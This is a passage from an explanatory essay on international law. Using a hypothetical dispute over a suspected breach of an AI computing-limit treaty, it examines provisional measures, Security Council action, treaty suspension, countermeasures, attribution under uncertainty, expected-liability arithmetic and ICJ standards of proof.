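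The evidence improved later. In April the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, without naming a state. In September British prosecutors charged two men whom the government identified as Russian military intelligence officers. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation.

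A state may have reason to declare a breach even when its response does not require one. May's declaration showed allies how serious Britain considered the attack and made it harder for her government to back down. But if State A said on Monday that another state was "highly likely" to be responsible and on Wednesday that it was "culpable", its adviser would want to know what State A had learned in between.

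### Provisional measures

A court can also act before anyone has established a breach. Article 41 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice lets the Court order provisional measures, which are temporary instructions that protect the parties' rights until it decides the case. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* traces the first version of the Court's test for ordering them to a 1951 dispute over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The Court first held that such orders are binding in *LaGrand* (2001).

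In an opinion published by the International Court of Justice (2024) in a case between Mexico and Ecuador, one judge listed the conditions that a request for provisional measures must meet, and proof of a breach is not among them. The Court must appear at first sight to have jurisdiction, the rights that the applicant claims must be plausible, and the measures must be linked to those rights. The matter must also be urgent, meaning that there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm.

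The Gambia's case against Myanmar shows how the test works. Both states were parties to the Genocide Convention, under which disputes about it can go to the International Court of Justice. To establish jurisdiction provisionally, the Court asked only whether some of the alleged acts were "capable of falling within" the Convention. It found that they were, and said it did not have to determine whether Myanmar had violated the Convention. The Gambia could bring the case even though it was not specially affected, because every party to the Convention has an interest in the others' compliance.

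Plausibility was the harder issue. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group as such, and Myanmar argued that, because the accusation was so grave, the Court should ask whether genocidal intent was plausibly the *only* inference from the evidence. The Court refused, because provisional measures exist to protect rights until the final decision. It relied heavily on a UN fact-finding mission that had found "reasonable grounds" to conclude that serious crimes, including genocide, had occurred and warranted prosecution. This graded finding fell well short of proof, but it helped make the claimed rights plausible. Myanmar had also conceded at the hearing that its forces might have used disproportionate force in some cases.

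The Gambia asked for six measures. The first three, on preventing genocide, restraining armed units and preserving evidence, were linked to the rights it claimed. The Court thought the sixth, access for UN investigators, was unnecessary. About 600,000 Rohingya were still in Rakhine State in September 2019, and the UN fact-finding mission had concluded that they remained at serious risk of genocide. Myanmar pointed to its plans to bring refugees home, but the Court said these did not seem enough to remove the *possibility* of irreparable harm.

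On 23 January 2020, ten weeks after The Gambia filed its case, the Court unanimously ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, to ensure that its forces did not commit them, to preserve evidence and to report regularly. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence, reports in *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court found on 19 November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide. The Court also found that Myanmar had breached the 2020 order's requirement to preserve evidence. The order had created a new obligation while the genocide accusation was still unproven, and breaching that obligation was a separate wrong.

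Inspectors' findings of 85 and 75 per cent would probably make State A's rights plausible too, although the Court has never set a numerical threshold for plausibility. *Genocide Without Intent?* (2026) calls the content of the plausibility test a mystery. The Court has sometimes been stricter than it was with Myanmar. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that in *Ukraine v. Russia* the Court refused measures under a treaty against financing terrorism because Ukraine's claimed rights under that treaty were not plausible.

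Urgency would be a bigger obstacle for State A. If the forbidden run ended last month, State A would have to point to some harm still to come, such as a second run, the release of the trained system or the deletion of the computing logs. An order to preserve the logs would suit the case well because it would place little burden on an innocent State B. An order admitting State A's inspectors is doubtful, given how the Court treated The Gambia's sixth request. In the Mexico and Ecuador case, the Court found no urgency because Ecuador had given assurances that it would protect the Mexican embassy's premises and archives. If State B promised the Court that it would keep its logs, State A might lose its request but still get much of what it wanted.

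State A first needs a court with jurisdiction. According to The Jerusalem Post's *What is the International Court of Justice?* (2026), only 75 of the UN's 193 members have accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance by a separate declaration, although over 300 treaties also refer disputes to the Court. Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of breaching the Genocide Convention through its role in the war in Darfur, but the Emirates had opted out of the Convention's disputes clause. On 5 May 2025 the Court rejected Sudan's request for provisional measures and, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Provisional Measures*, removed the case from its list in the same order.

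That September the Court also refused Equatorial Guinea's request for provisional measures against France over the return of property. According to Verfassungsblog's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (2025), the order was part of a recent move away from taking the conditions in sequence. An adviser can therefore expect the Court to go quickly to the weakest part of a request. Other courts also order provisional measures. In ITLOS's *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority* (2026), a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal instructed the Authority on 18 July 2026, before deciding the case, to respect due process in an inquiry concerning a mining company.

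Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) finds that states have failed to comply with the substance of provisional measures in around half of cases since 2001, but always comply with orders to submit reports. Until recently, outsiders usually could not read those reports. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) describes an amendment, in force since 2 February 2026, to make them public. State A could then at least compare State B's official account with its own satellite data.

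Some obligations concern risk itself. In 2007 the Court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, but *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (Pavlopoulos, 2026) reports that the Court recognises that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. If an AI agreement contained a duty to prevent forbidden runs and a court read it the same way, State A might be able to show that State B had ignored a serious risk, even if it could not prove that the run took place.

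### Threats to the peace

The UN Security Council can also act without a breach of international law. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", and it can then recommend or order measures. The determination is yes or no, but a threat concerns what may happen next and need not be anyone's fault. In 2014 the Council determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security.

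The Lockerbie bombing is closer to the example case. A bomb destroyed an American airliner over Scotland in 1988, and three years later American and Scottish prosecutors accused two Libyans. Libya would not hand them over. It had also not shown that it had renounced terrorism or responded fully to the Council's earlier requests, and in March 1992 the Council determined in Resolution 748 that these failures were a threat to the peace. The Council imposed an arms embargo and a ban on flights. No court had yet tried either man. In 2001 a Scottish court convicted one and acquitted the other.

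Libya had asked the International Court to protect it from this pressure. The Court declined, reasoning that Libya's duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the aviation treaty Libya relied on, because Article 103 of the Charter puts Charter obligations first. The same rule could help State A. If the Council ordered all states to stop selling chips to State B, State A could comply even if a trade agreement forbade it, and would not have to prove that State B had carried out the run.

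The Council can also take smaller steps. Under Article 34 it may investigate whether a situation is likely to endanger peace, and under Article 40 it may call for interim measures without prejudice to anyone's legal position. A call for State B to halt large runs while inspectors finish their work would fit Article 40 well.

But an Article 39 decision needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Resolution 748 passed by ten votes to none, with five abstentions, including China's. The United States and China, the states most able to exceed a computing limit, could therefore veto a decision. The Council probably could not act under Article 39 on a breach by either of them or a close ally, however strong the evidence.

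### The Krasnoyarsk radar

For years, the United States graded its suspicions in its reports on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements. President Ronald Reagan's first such report to Congress, in January 1984, found that the Soviet Union had violated several agreements, but it stated other findings less firmly. It called the deployment of one missile a "probable" violation, found it "likely" that some Soviet nuclear tests had exceeded an agreed size, and concluded that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, "almost certainly" violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The report attached no percentages to these terms.

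The ABM Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a radar deep inland could also help guide defensive missiles. American intelligence spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar under construction in 1983. It stood some 750 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The doubt was mainly about the radar's purpose, since the building itself was visible.

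In February 1985 the next report dropped the qualification and said that the radar "constitutes a violation". It referred to further evidence received during 1984, but gave the same reasons as before, which were the radar's location, orientation and capability. The two reports do not show how much of the change came from better evidence and how much from a decision to speak more plainly.

The American government used measures that did not depend on that change. It pressed its case in the treaty's joint commission for compliance questions, where it had first raised the issue of the radar in 1983. By 1988 it was refusing to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. No state has a general duty to sign a new treaty, so the refusal was lawful whatever the radar was for. The Soviet government let American congressmen visit the unfinished site in 1987, and in September 1989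 it promised to dismantle the radar. A month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been an open violation of the existing treaty.

The "almost certainly" finding had been right, but the other wordings were less reliable. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that measurements of Soviet nuclear tests were consistent with the agreed limit, which undercut the finding of a "likely" violation. The 1984 report had also stated without qualification that the Soviet Union was involved in using toxin weapons in South-East Asia, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues argued that the yellow spots offered as evidence were bee droppings. A categorical finding can therefore rest on weaker evidence than a graded one, so State A's adviser should examine the evidence behind either.

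### Suspending the AI agreement

In 1988 the United States warned that it might declare the radar a material breach of the ABM Treaty. It never took that step, for which it would most clearly have needed a real violation. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a treaty between two states entitles the other party to end or suspend it. A breach is material if it is a repudiation that the Convention does not allow, or if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In an agreement about computing limits, a limit would almost certainly be such a provision.

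If the AI agreement has many parties, State A has less freedom. The other parties may suspend or end the agreement by unanimous decision. A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the agreement between itself and the state in breach. A party may also suspend its own obligations towards everyone if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers often give disarmament treaties as an example of this, and a computing limit could be another, since each state may accept the limit only because its rivals do. Under Article 65, State A would have to give written notice with its reasons and normally wait three months for objections.

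Unlike a countermeasure, suspension under Article 60 changes what the treaty requires of State A. But it also depends on an actual breach, even though no court needs to have found one. If the probability of a breach is only 64 per cent, State A may well have no right to suspend the treaty. If it relied on the suspension to train an enormous system of its own, it could become the first party to break the limit.

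A notice ending a treaty over an expected breach can come too early, even if the breach later occurs. In the Danube dam case, Hungary gave notice in May 1992 that it was ending its treaty with Czechoslovakia, which was preparing to divert the river. The International Court held that the notice was premature because Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it diverted the river that October.

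State A could instead use a withdrawal clause, if the agreement has one. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice. It did not allege a Russian breach, but cited the threat of missile attack from other countries. Withdrawal would be lawful whether the probability of breach was 64 per cent or zero. But in freeing itself from the limit, State A would also give up the rest of the agreement, including any right to further reports from the inspectors.

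## Taking countermeasures before any court has ruled

State A may prefer to keep the AI agreement and press State B to comply with it. If diplomacy and retorsion fail, it can consider a countermeasure, such as suspending its obligation under a trade agreement to admit State B's goods duty-free. State A does not need a court's permission, but the suspension is lawful only if State B committed a wrongful act, and State A has only a 64 per cent finding that it did.

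Countermeasures are useful because no central authority makes states keep their obligations. But they are still one of the most controversial parts of the Articles after more than twenty years, according to a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024).

### The steps a state must follow

State A must first decide that a breach occurred and which state committed it, because Article 49 allows countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrongful act. Eichensehr, in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint*, notes the same limit on states responding to cyberattacks. State A should also identify which obligation State B broke. If the agreement requires State B to prevent private runs, failing to prevent one would probably be less serious than conducting a run itself and would justify only a milder response.

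Under Article 52, State A must then call on State B to stop the wrongful act, if it is continuing, and to make reparation. Governments usually negotiate at length before considering countermeasures, and the International Law Commission accepts that a state that has already presented its claim need not repeat it. A protest that begins "if the inspectors are right" may be too tentative to count as a demand.

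State A must also notify State B of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may do both when it makes its demand. In its statement on international law in cyberspace, Costa Rica treats these steps as customary law meant to keep disputes from escalating. They also help prevent mistakes, because an innocent State B can produce its computing logs before State A suspends anything.

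State A may take urgent measures to preserve its rights without first notifying State B or offering to negotiate. For example, it may temporarily freeze State B's accounts in its banks without warning, because State B could move the money within hours of receiving one. State A still needs a real breach, and it has to act before hearing State B's explanation. Britain reads the duty to notify more loosely. In 2018 its attorney general said that Britain did not consider itself always obliged to give notice when responding to a covert cyber intrusion. His view is recorded in CCDCOE's *Scenario 21*, part of an online collection of worked legal problems called the Cyber Law Toolkit.

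However strong its evidence, State A may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or break a peremptory norm as a countermeasure under Article 50. It also may not arrest State B's diplomats or search their embassy, though it may expel them. The Commission reasons that diplomats would otherwise become hostages for their government's conduct.

The countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury. It does not have to concern the obligation that State B broke, although a response in the same field is more likely to be proportionate. If State A exceeded the computing limit itself, State C could rightly complain, because A owes that limit to all the parties and a countermeasure excuses non-performance only towards the state responsible for the breach. State A can avoid this problem by suspending its obligations under a trade agreement between A and B alone. Companies elsewhere may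 lose business, but they have no complaint under the law of countermeasures unless State A has violated rights of their own.

State A may use a countermeasure only to make the other state comply, not to punish it. If the forbidden run has ended, State A can still use countermeasures to obtain reparation. In *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007), an arbitral tribunal rejected Mexico's defence that a tax which harmed American investors was a countermeasure against the United States. The tribunal found that Mexico had not imposed the tax to make the United States comply with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). It also found the tax disproportionate, because Mexico could have pursued that aim without harming the investors.

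State A must also choose, as far as possible, a measure that lets it resume its obligation later. This rule limits the harm from a mistake. State A can restore duty-free entry in a day, although State B's exporters may have lost contracts by then. State A could not undo the damage if it used a cyber operation to erase State B's trained systems.

Under Article 53, countermeasures must end as soon as the responsible state has stopped the wrongful act and made reparation. In 2008, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body cited this Article in a dispute over hormone-treated beef to support its view that countermeasures may continue until the other side has fully complied. Evidence of compliance can be as uncertain as evidence of breach. Suppose State B pays compensation and reports that it has deleted the trained system, and the inspectors are 70 per cent sure that it has. If the report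 is true, State A must restore duty-free entry at once, even if it still has honest doubts.

### States that are not directly injured

These rules cover only countermeasures by an injured state. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the breach either specially affects it or radically changes every party's position. The rules on suspending a treaty with many parties use much the same tests. If breaking a computing limit does not meet the second test, State A would have to show that the run specially affected it, for example because State B had used the trained system against State A's networks.

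Other parties to the agreement could demand that State B stop, but it is unclear whether they could take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures", and the International Law Commission avoided the word "countermeasures" there to leave the matter open. It found that few states had taken such countermeasures and that no right to take them was clearly recognised.

In 1981, for example, after Poland imposed martial law, the United States and other Western countries suspended the landing rights of the Polish and Soviet airlines without following the procedures in their aviation treaties. In 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, Britain planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that their aviation agreement required, but then banned Yugoslav flights at once. It argued that President Slobodan Milošević had forfeited the notice period "on moral and political grounds",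 probably because it was not confident that it had a legal right to impose the ban.

More recent statements about cyber operations have not settled whether states may take countermeasures in support of a victim. CCDCOE reports that Estonia argued in 2019 that they may, and that New Zealand has given the idea some support. France rejects it, and Canada said in 2022 that there was not yet enough state practice to show that the law allows it. CCDCOE treats Estonia's position as a proposal for developing the law.

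State A's allies would be safer with retorsion. If ten of them suspended treaty obligations because of the same inspectors' report, their judgements would not be independent, and all ten would have committed wrongful acts if the report was wrong.

### Acting at one's peril

The International Law Commission says that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". If State B did not carry out the run, State A must resume performance of the trade agreement and compensate State B for its losses. If State B did carry out the run, State A would have met the condition that there was a breach, even if it acted on little more than a hunch.

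Being right about the breach does not always justify a countermeasure, as Slovakia, Czechoslovakia's successor, found in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case over dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, citing environmental dangers. Czechoslovakia then diverted the river through a substitute project on its own territory, known as Variant C.

In *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected Hungary's plea of necessity, so Hungary's earlier breach was not in doubt. Czechoslovakia had directed its response at the right state and had asked Hungary to resume work. But its diversion of the Danube, known as Variant C, took between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water before returning it to the main river. The Court found this disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share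 of a common resource. It did not go on to decide whether the diversion was reversible.

One judge disagreed, writing in an opinion published by the ICJ (1997) that Czechoslovakia was "fully entitled" to use Variant C as a countermeasure while Hungary persisted in its breach. Slovakia itself had raised this defence only as an alternative argument. A state that calls its act a countermeasure accepts that the act would otherwise be unlawful, and Slovakia's main position was that Variant C was lawful.

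State A's adviser should therefore allow for more than the doubt about State B's conduct. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that suspending the duty-free rules is proportionate and meets the other conditions, assuming that State B committed the breach. The probability that the suspension is lawful is then:

0.6375 × 0.8 = 0.51, or 51 per cent.

The Arbitral Tribunal's *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), between France and the United States, is harder to reconcile with the rule that a state acts at its peril. A 1960 exchange of notes allowed American airlines to fly from the west coast to Paris via London. In 1978 Pan Am announced that it would move its passengers to a smaller aircraft in London, and France objected that the two countries' 1946 air agreement forbade this. After French police intervened against a Pan Am flight, the United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights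 to Los Angeles.

In the award, published by the United Nations as *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement*, the tribunal wrote that a state may take countermeasures when a situation "in one State's view" results in a violation by another. It also said it would judge the American action "regardless of the answer" to whether France had broken the agreement. These remarks could support the view, which the International Law Commission rejects, that a sincere belief in a violation is enough to justify countermeasures. But the tribunal then asked whether the American action would have been unlawful even if France had committed a breach, so it was apparently assuming a breach for the sake of argument.

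The tribunal had already decided, by two votes to one, that the treaty allowed American airlines to change aircraft in London provided the service remained continuous. Paul Reuter, the dissenting arbitrator, thought the treaty left the matter unresolved, so the airlines needed France's permission. Yet he joined the unanimous ruling that the American response was lawful. His vote could suggest that he thought it was enough for the United States to believe France had committed a breach. But he also wrote that France could refuse permission only on limited grounds, so he may have thought that France had committed a breach for a different reason from the majority's.

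Even if the award protected sincere beliefs, it would not help State A much, because France and the United States knew what Pan Am had done and disagreed about what their treaty meant, while State A is unsure what happened inside State B's data centres.

The arbitrators were more lenient on proportionality than the ICJ later was in the Danube case. They weighed both the airlines' losses and the principle at stake for American air transport policy, and concluded that the response was not clearly disproportionate. They admitted that the judgement was very approximate, and Reuter had serious doubts about it. They also warned of escalation, calling countermeasures "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". A state that takes countermeasures while arbitration is being arranged must do everything it can to speed up the arbitration.

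State A could also lose even if State B had committed a breach. In *Corn Products v. Mexico* (2008), an American company challenged a Mexican tax under NAFTA. Mexico argued that the tax was a countermeasure against earlier breaches by the United States. According to the International Law Commission's materials, the tribunal called a prior breach an "absolute precondition" for a countermeasure. But the United States was not a party to the case, so the tribunal had no power to decide whether it had committed one, and Mexico's defence failed. The tribunal also held that the company had its own rights, which a countermeasure against its government could not remove. If companies from State B can sue State A under an investment treaty, State A might have to compensate them even if the forbidden run took place.

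### Honest mistakes and false flags

Much of the debate about honest mistakes concerns cyber operations, because attackers can hide their identity and plant evidence against somebody else. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 21*, a country's intelligence agency covertly attacks another country's electricity grid with malware that deletes system files. Power fails in several places, and some regions lose online government services for about a week. The attacker has built the malware from code and tools that point to a third country, one of its rivals. The victim's intelligence seems to confirm the false trail, so the victim retaliates against the innocent country's grid and causes a nationwide blackout.

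CCDCOE concludes that the victim is responsible for the blackout. The innocent country had committed no wrongful act, so the retaliation could not be a lawful countermeasure. The victim's mistake does not excuse the retaliation either. The Articles do not list mistake as an excuse, and in CCDCOE's view a state cannot bring it under any of the excuses they do list. CCDCOE acknowledges a few contrary opinions but notes that they are often undeveloped.

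The attacker is responsible for its attack on the victim but not, in CCDCOE's analysis, for the retaliation it provoked. The attacker did not control or coerce the victim, and deceiving the victim does not count as assisting it. General international law does not forbid tricking another state into a wrongful act. So if a rival of State B planted false computing logs for the inspectors to find, State A could owe State B compensation for lost trade while the rival owed State B nothing for the suspension. The parties to an AI agreement could close this gap by making it a breach to falsify evidence.

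CCDCOE also hosted the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations (Jensen, 2018). Under the manual, a state considering a response should act as a reasonable state would in the same circumstances, which includes considering how reliable, direct and specific its information is. But according to CCDCOE, a majority of the experts held that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong target commits a wrongful act even if its attribution was reasonable.

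### How sure a government should be

Several governments have described how sure a state should be before it holds another responsible for a cyber operation. CCDCOE's *Attribution* quotes Germany's 2021 position, which requires "a sufficient level of confidence". Estonia's president said in 2019 that attribution must be reasonable but does not require absolute certainty. Brazil was stricter in 2021, insisting that the difficulty of tracing cyber operations does not justify a lower standard. It had warned in 2020 that countermeasures carry a high risk of hitting innocent actors. Many states, including the United Kingdom, deny that they have any legal duty to publish their evidence.

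None of these positions includes a percentage, and a government that was 64 per cent sure could probably argue that it had met the German or the Estonian test. The positions mainly concern the decision to accuse. A standard for how confident a state must be before acting does not by itself excuse a state that meets the standard but turns out to be wrong.

Legal scholars also disagree about whether any standard applies before a dispute reaches a court. A Chinese team and a European team wrote *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) in a project that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy helped to run. The two teams agreed that no uniform standard of proof was practical for cyber operations. They described the prevailing view as a sliding scale, on which a more severe response requires stronger proof. They also noted that the Czech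 Republic's 2024 position asks for "a sufficient degree of certainty", which is no more precise than Germany's wording.

The European team found that international law prescribes no standard of proof for a state acting on its own. The state runs the risk that a wrong attribution will make its response unlawful. The Chinese team argued that countermeasures should rest on evidence that meets a certain threshold, although it was unsure whether anyone could define that threshold clearly. The European position is closer to the Articles, which contain no such threshold. But the Chinese team's concern is reasonable, because under the European approach a government that acts on flimsy evidence faces no legal consequence for its carelessness if it happens to be right.

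The teams also disagreed about unlawfully obtained evidence. Suppose State A hacks into State B's data centre and copies logs that prove the run took place. According to Chen and colleagues, the Chinese team would in principle reject such evidence and consider a response based on it unlawful. The European team held that the countermeasure could still be lawful if the attribution was correct, but that State A would be separately responsible for any unlawful intrusion. Hacking could therefore make State A more certain about State B's conduct but also give State B a legal claim against State A.

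In a 2022 paper for CCDCOE, whose overview ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* reprints, Jeremy Davis objects that the law tolerates no error in countermeasures but accepts reasonable errors in self-defence, where a state may use military force. He proposes changing the law so that countermeasures require only that the attribution be more likely right than wrong, while self-defence requires clear and convincing evidence. His reading of the current law is open to challenge, because in the *Oil Platforms* case (2003) the ICJ described the requirement that self-defence be necessary as strict and objective.

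Davis also writes that the present rule in effect holds states to proof "beyond reasonable doubt". That is true as a warning to cautious governments, but an actual standard of proof would protect a government that had overwhelming evidence and was still wrong, and would condemn one that had weak evidence and was right. The objective rule does the opposite in both cases.

The table shows how each approach would treat State A if it is 64 per cent sure and meets all the other conditions. The Chinese team did not give a numerical threshold, so the 75 per cent used in the table is an assumption.

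| Approach | If State B committed the breach | If State B is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective rule in the commentary to Article 49 | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Objective rule plus a 75 per cent threshold | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Davis's proposal | Lawful | Lawful |

Davis's proposal would make it easier for victims of real breaches to respond, but an innocent State B would have to bear its own losses. If the probability of a breach is 64 per cent, that would happen in about 36 of every hundred similar cases.

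### The arithmetic of acting on 64 per cent

State A's adviser can at least estimate what a mistake would cost. Suppose that the suspension would cause State B 100 million dollars of damage. If State B carried out the run and State A followed the other rules, State A owes nothing. If State B is innocent, State A owes the full 100 million. The chance of error is 1 − 0.6375, or 0.3625, so State A's expected liability is:

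0.3625 × 100 million = 36.25 million, or about 36 million dollars.

This is an average over many such decisions. In this one, State A would owe either nothing or 100 million.

The estimate leaves out the possibility that State A is right but cannot prove it. State A would have to justify the suspension if State B sued over the trade agreement. If a tribunal would fail to recognise a real breach one time in five, the expected liability rises by 0.6375 × 0.2 × 100 million, or 12.75 million, to 49 million.

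State A also has something to gain if State B is guilty. Let *p* be the probability of a breach, *G* the gain from acting on a real breach and *L* the loss from acting on a false one. Both *G* and *L* are measured against doing nothing. On average, acting pays if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, State A should act only if a breach is more than 50 per cent likely. If the loss from a mistake is three times the gain from success, so that *L* = 3*G*, the threshold is 3*G*/4*G*, or 75 per cent.

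| Loss from a mistake | Acting pays above |
|---|---|
| One ninth of the gain | 10% |
| Half the gain | 33% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| Three times the gain | 75% |
| Nine times the gain | 90% |

At 64 per cent, acting is worthwhile for State A if a mistake would cost less than about 1.76 times the gain. If *L*, the cost of a mistake, is 100 million dollars, the gain would have to exceed about 57 million.

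Estimating *G* and *L* is the hard part. The gain depends on how likely the countermeasure is to work. If full compliance is worth 200 million to State A and the suspension has an even chance of producing it, *G* is only 100 million, before subtracting what State A's own importers would lose. The loss includes compensation, retaliation by State B and damage to State A's reputation. It may also include the AI agreement, if State B is innocent and decides to leave.

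Doing nothing is seldom the only alternative to a countermeasure. Suppose *G* and *L* are both 100 million, so the countermeasure is worth 63.75 − 36.25 = 27.5 million on average. If a package of visa refusals and export restrictions that breaks no obligation is worth 20 million whether or not State B is guilty, the countermeasure is better by only 7.5 million. The probability of guilt above which the countermeasure is the better choice rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

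State A could also wait for better evidence. An inspection that settled what happened and who ordered it would let State A avoid acting against an innocent State B. In the same example, such an inspection would be worth up to 36.25 million dollars to State A, less the cost of any delay. Waiting would make less sense if State B was about to release the trained system.

State A can use such calculations to decide whether the risk is worth taking, but they do not make the countermeasure lawful. *G* and *L* measure State A's interests, and they include State B's losses only to the extent that State A expects to suffer consequences for them. If State B is too weak to retaliate and no court has jurisdiction, State A may lose very little by making a mistake. If *L* were one ninth of *G*, State A would find it worthwhile to act on a 10 per cent probability of breach, although nine out of ten states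 treated this way would be innocent. State B's rights under the trade agreement do not depend on its power to enforce them.

Stronger evidence does not remove the problem. If State A's government were 95 per cent confident, it might easily decide to suspend the trade agreement, but in about one such case in twenty it would be breaking the agreement with an innocent state.

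## How courts turn degrees of proof into a ruling

State A may sue over the forbidden run, or State B may sue over the suspended trade agreement. In either case, the judges must decide whether State B carried out the run, and their answer must be yes or no rather than a probability such as 64 per cent.

Neither the Articles nor the ICJ's Statute specifies how convinced judges must be. The nearest provision in the Statute, Article 53, applies when a party fails to appear, and requires the Court to satisfy itself that the other side's claim is "well founded in fact and law". Judges have therefore had to work out the standard of proof case by case.

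### From the burden of proof to the operative part

A court starts with the burden of proof. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ (2007) repeated that the party asserting a fact must prove it, so State A would have to prove the run even if State B brought the case.

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is too weak. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026) distinguishes this burden from the tactical choices a respondent faces during a case. State B has no duty to prove that its data centre was used only to answer customers' questions. But if State A's evidence looks strong and State B offers no other explanation, the judges are more likely to find that State A has met its burden.

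State A's main difficulty is that State B holds the computing logs. Under Article 49 of its Statute, the ICJ can ask a party for documents and take formal note of a refusal, but it does not always use this power. Bosnia wanted the complete records of the Supreme Defence Council in Belgrade, parts of which the other side had blacked out as military secrets. The Court declined to request them, observing that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Court has sometimes been more helpful to claimants, as in *Diallo* (2010), a case about a Guinean businessman whom the Congo had expelled. It did not make Guinea prove that officials had skipped the required procedures, because officials can normally show that they followed them.

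The judges then weigh the evidence. In 2007 the ICJ said that the value of a report depends on its source, the process that produced it and the kind of statement it contains. It applied this test to the criminal tribunal's work, which consisted largely of graded findings. It gave no weight to the prosecutor's charges, or to decisions in which judges found only "reasonable grounds" to believe that a suspect had committed a crime. It treated findings of fact made after a full trial as highly persuasive. The case of the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik shows why the difference matters. In August 2005 his judges refused to dismiss a genocide charge halfway through the trial because the evidence could support a conviction, but a year later they acquitted him of genocide.

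A court would not simply adopt the inspectors' 85 and 75 per cent either. It would ask how they reached those figures and whether State B had a chance to answer them.

Finally, the court asks whether the evidence on each element meets the standard of proof. If it does, the judges treat the fact as established and reason as if it were certain. Their conclusions go into the operative part, the list of binding decisions at the end of a judgment, which includes no degrees of doubt. In 2007 the ICJ concluded that Bosnia had not proved its main accusation to the required standard, but the operative part stated that Serbia "has not committed genocide", which sounds like a finding of innocence. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015) the Court worded its equally binding decision more carefully, and only rejected Croatia's claim.

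The operative part records how the judges voted, but the votes do not measure probability, and a nine-to-six decision binds the parties as firmly as a unanimous one. Under Article 61 of the Statute, new evidence can reopen a case only if a party discovers a decisive fact that it did not know before and applies within ten years of the judgment. In 2017, days before that deadline, the Court received a request to reopen the 2007 judgment, but it took no action because Bosnia's competent authorities had not decided to apply.

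### Mines, missiles and an unstated standard

The ICJ has linked the standard of proof to the gravity of the charge since its first case, *Corfu Channel*. The ICJ (1949) considered several theories of how Albania might be responsible for the mines that damaged two British destroyers. Britain hardly tried to prove that Albania, which had no navy, had laid them itself. It argued instead that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A witness said he had seen mines loaded onto the ships, which left port about four days before the explosions and returned a few days after them. The Court sent two experts to the port to check his account, but decided that it was not enough, because so grave a charge would need "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

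Britain's fallback argument was that Albania must at least have known about the minefield. The Court said that a state does not necessarily know everything that happens in its waters, and that its control over them does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control often keeps direct evidence out of the victim's reach, the Court allowed the victim to rely more freely on inferences, as long as they leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

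The inferences here were strong. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel. Laying the mines would have taken more than two hours within sight of its lookout posts, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. Albania had protested about the British minesweeping without complaining that anyone had mined its waters. The Court held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it had known of the danger and had not warned the ships.

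State A could use the same approach. Even if it could not prove that State B's government ordered the run, it might be able to show that a government that operates the power grid must have noticed it. This would help only if the agreement obliged State B to prevent or report private runs.

In *Oil Platforms* (2003) the standard was less clear. The United States Navy had destroyed Iranian oil installations in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, and the United States pleaded self-defence. Although Iran had brought the case, the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked first. It cited a missile strike on an American-flagged tanker and a mine that damaged an American warship. Other mines found in the same area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since Iraq had been laying mines too. It found that the United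 States had not met its burden of proof for either incident.

Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected in a separate opinion that the Court had called the evidence insufficient without stating what would have been sufficient. She accepted that graver charges call for more confidence in the evidence, but thought this principle gave the parties little guidance. State A's adviser has the same problem, because "highly suggestive" might describe a finding of 64 per cent or one of 90 per cent, and the evidence the Court described that way in 2003 was not enough.

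### "Fully conclusive" evidence

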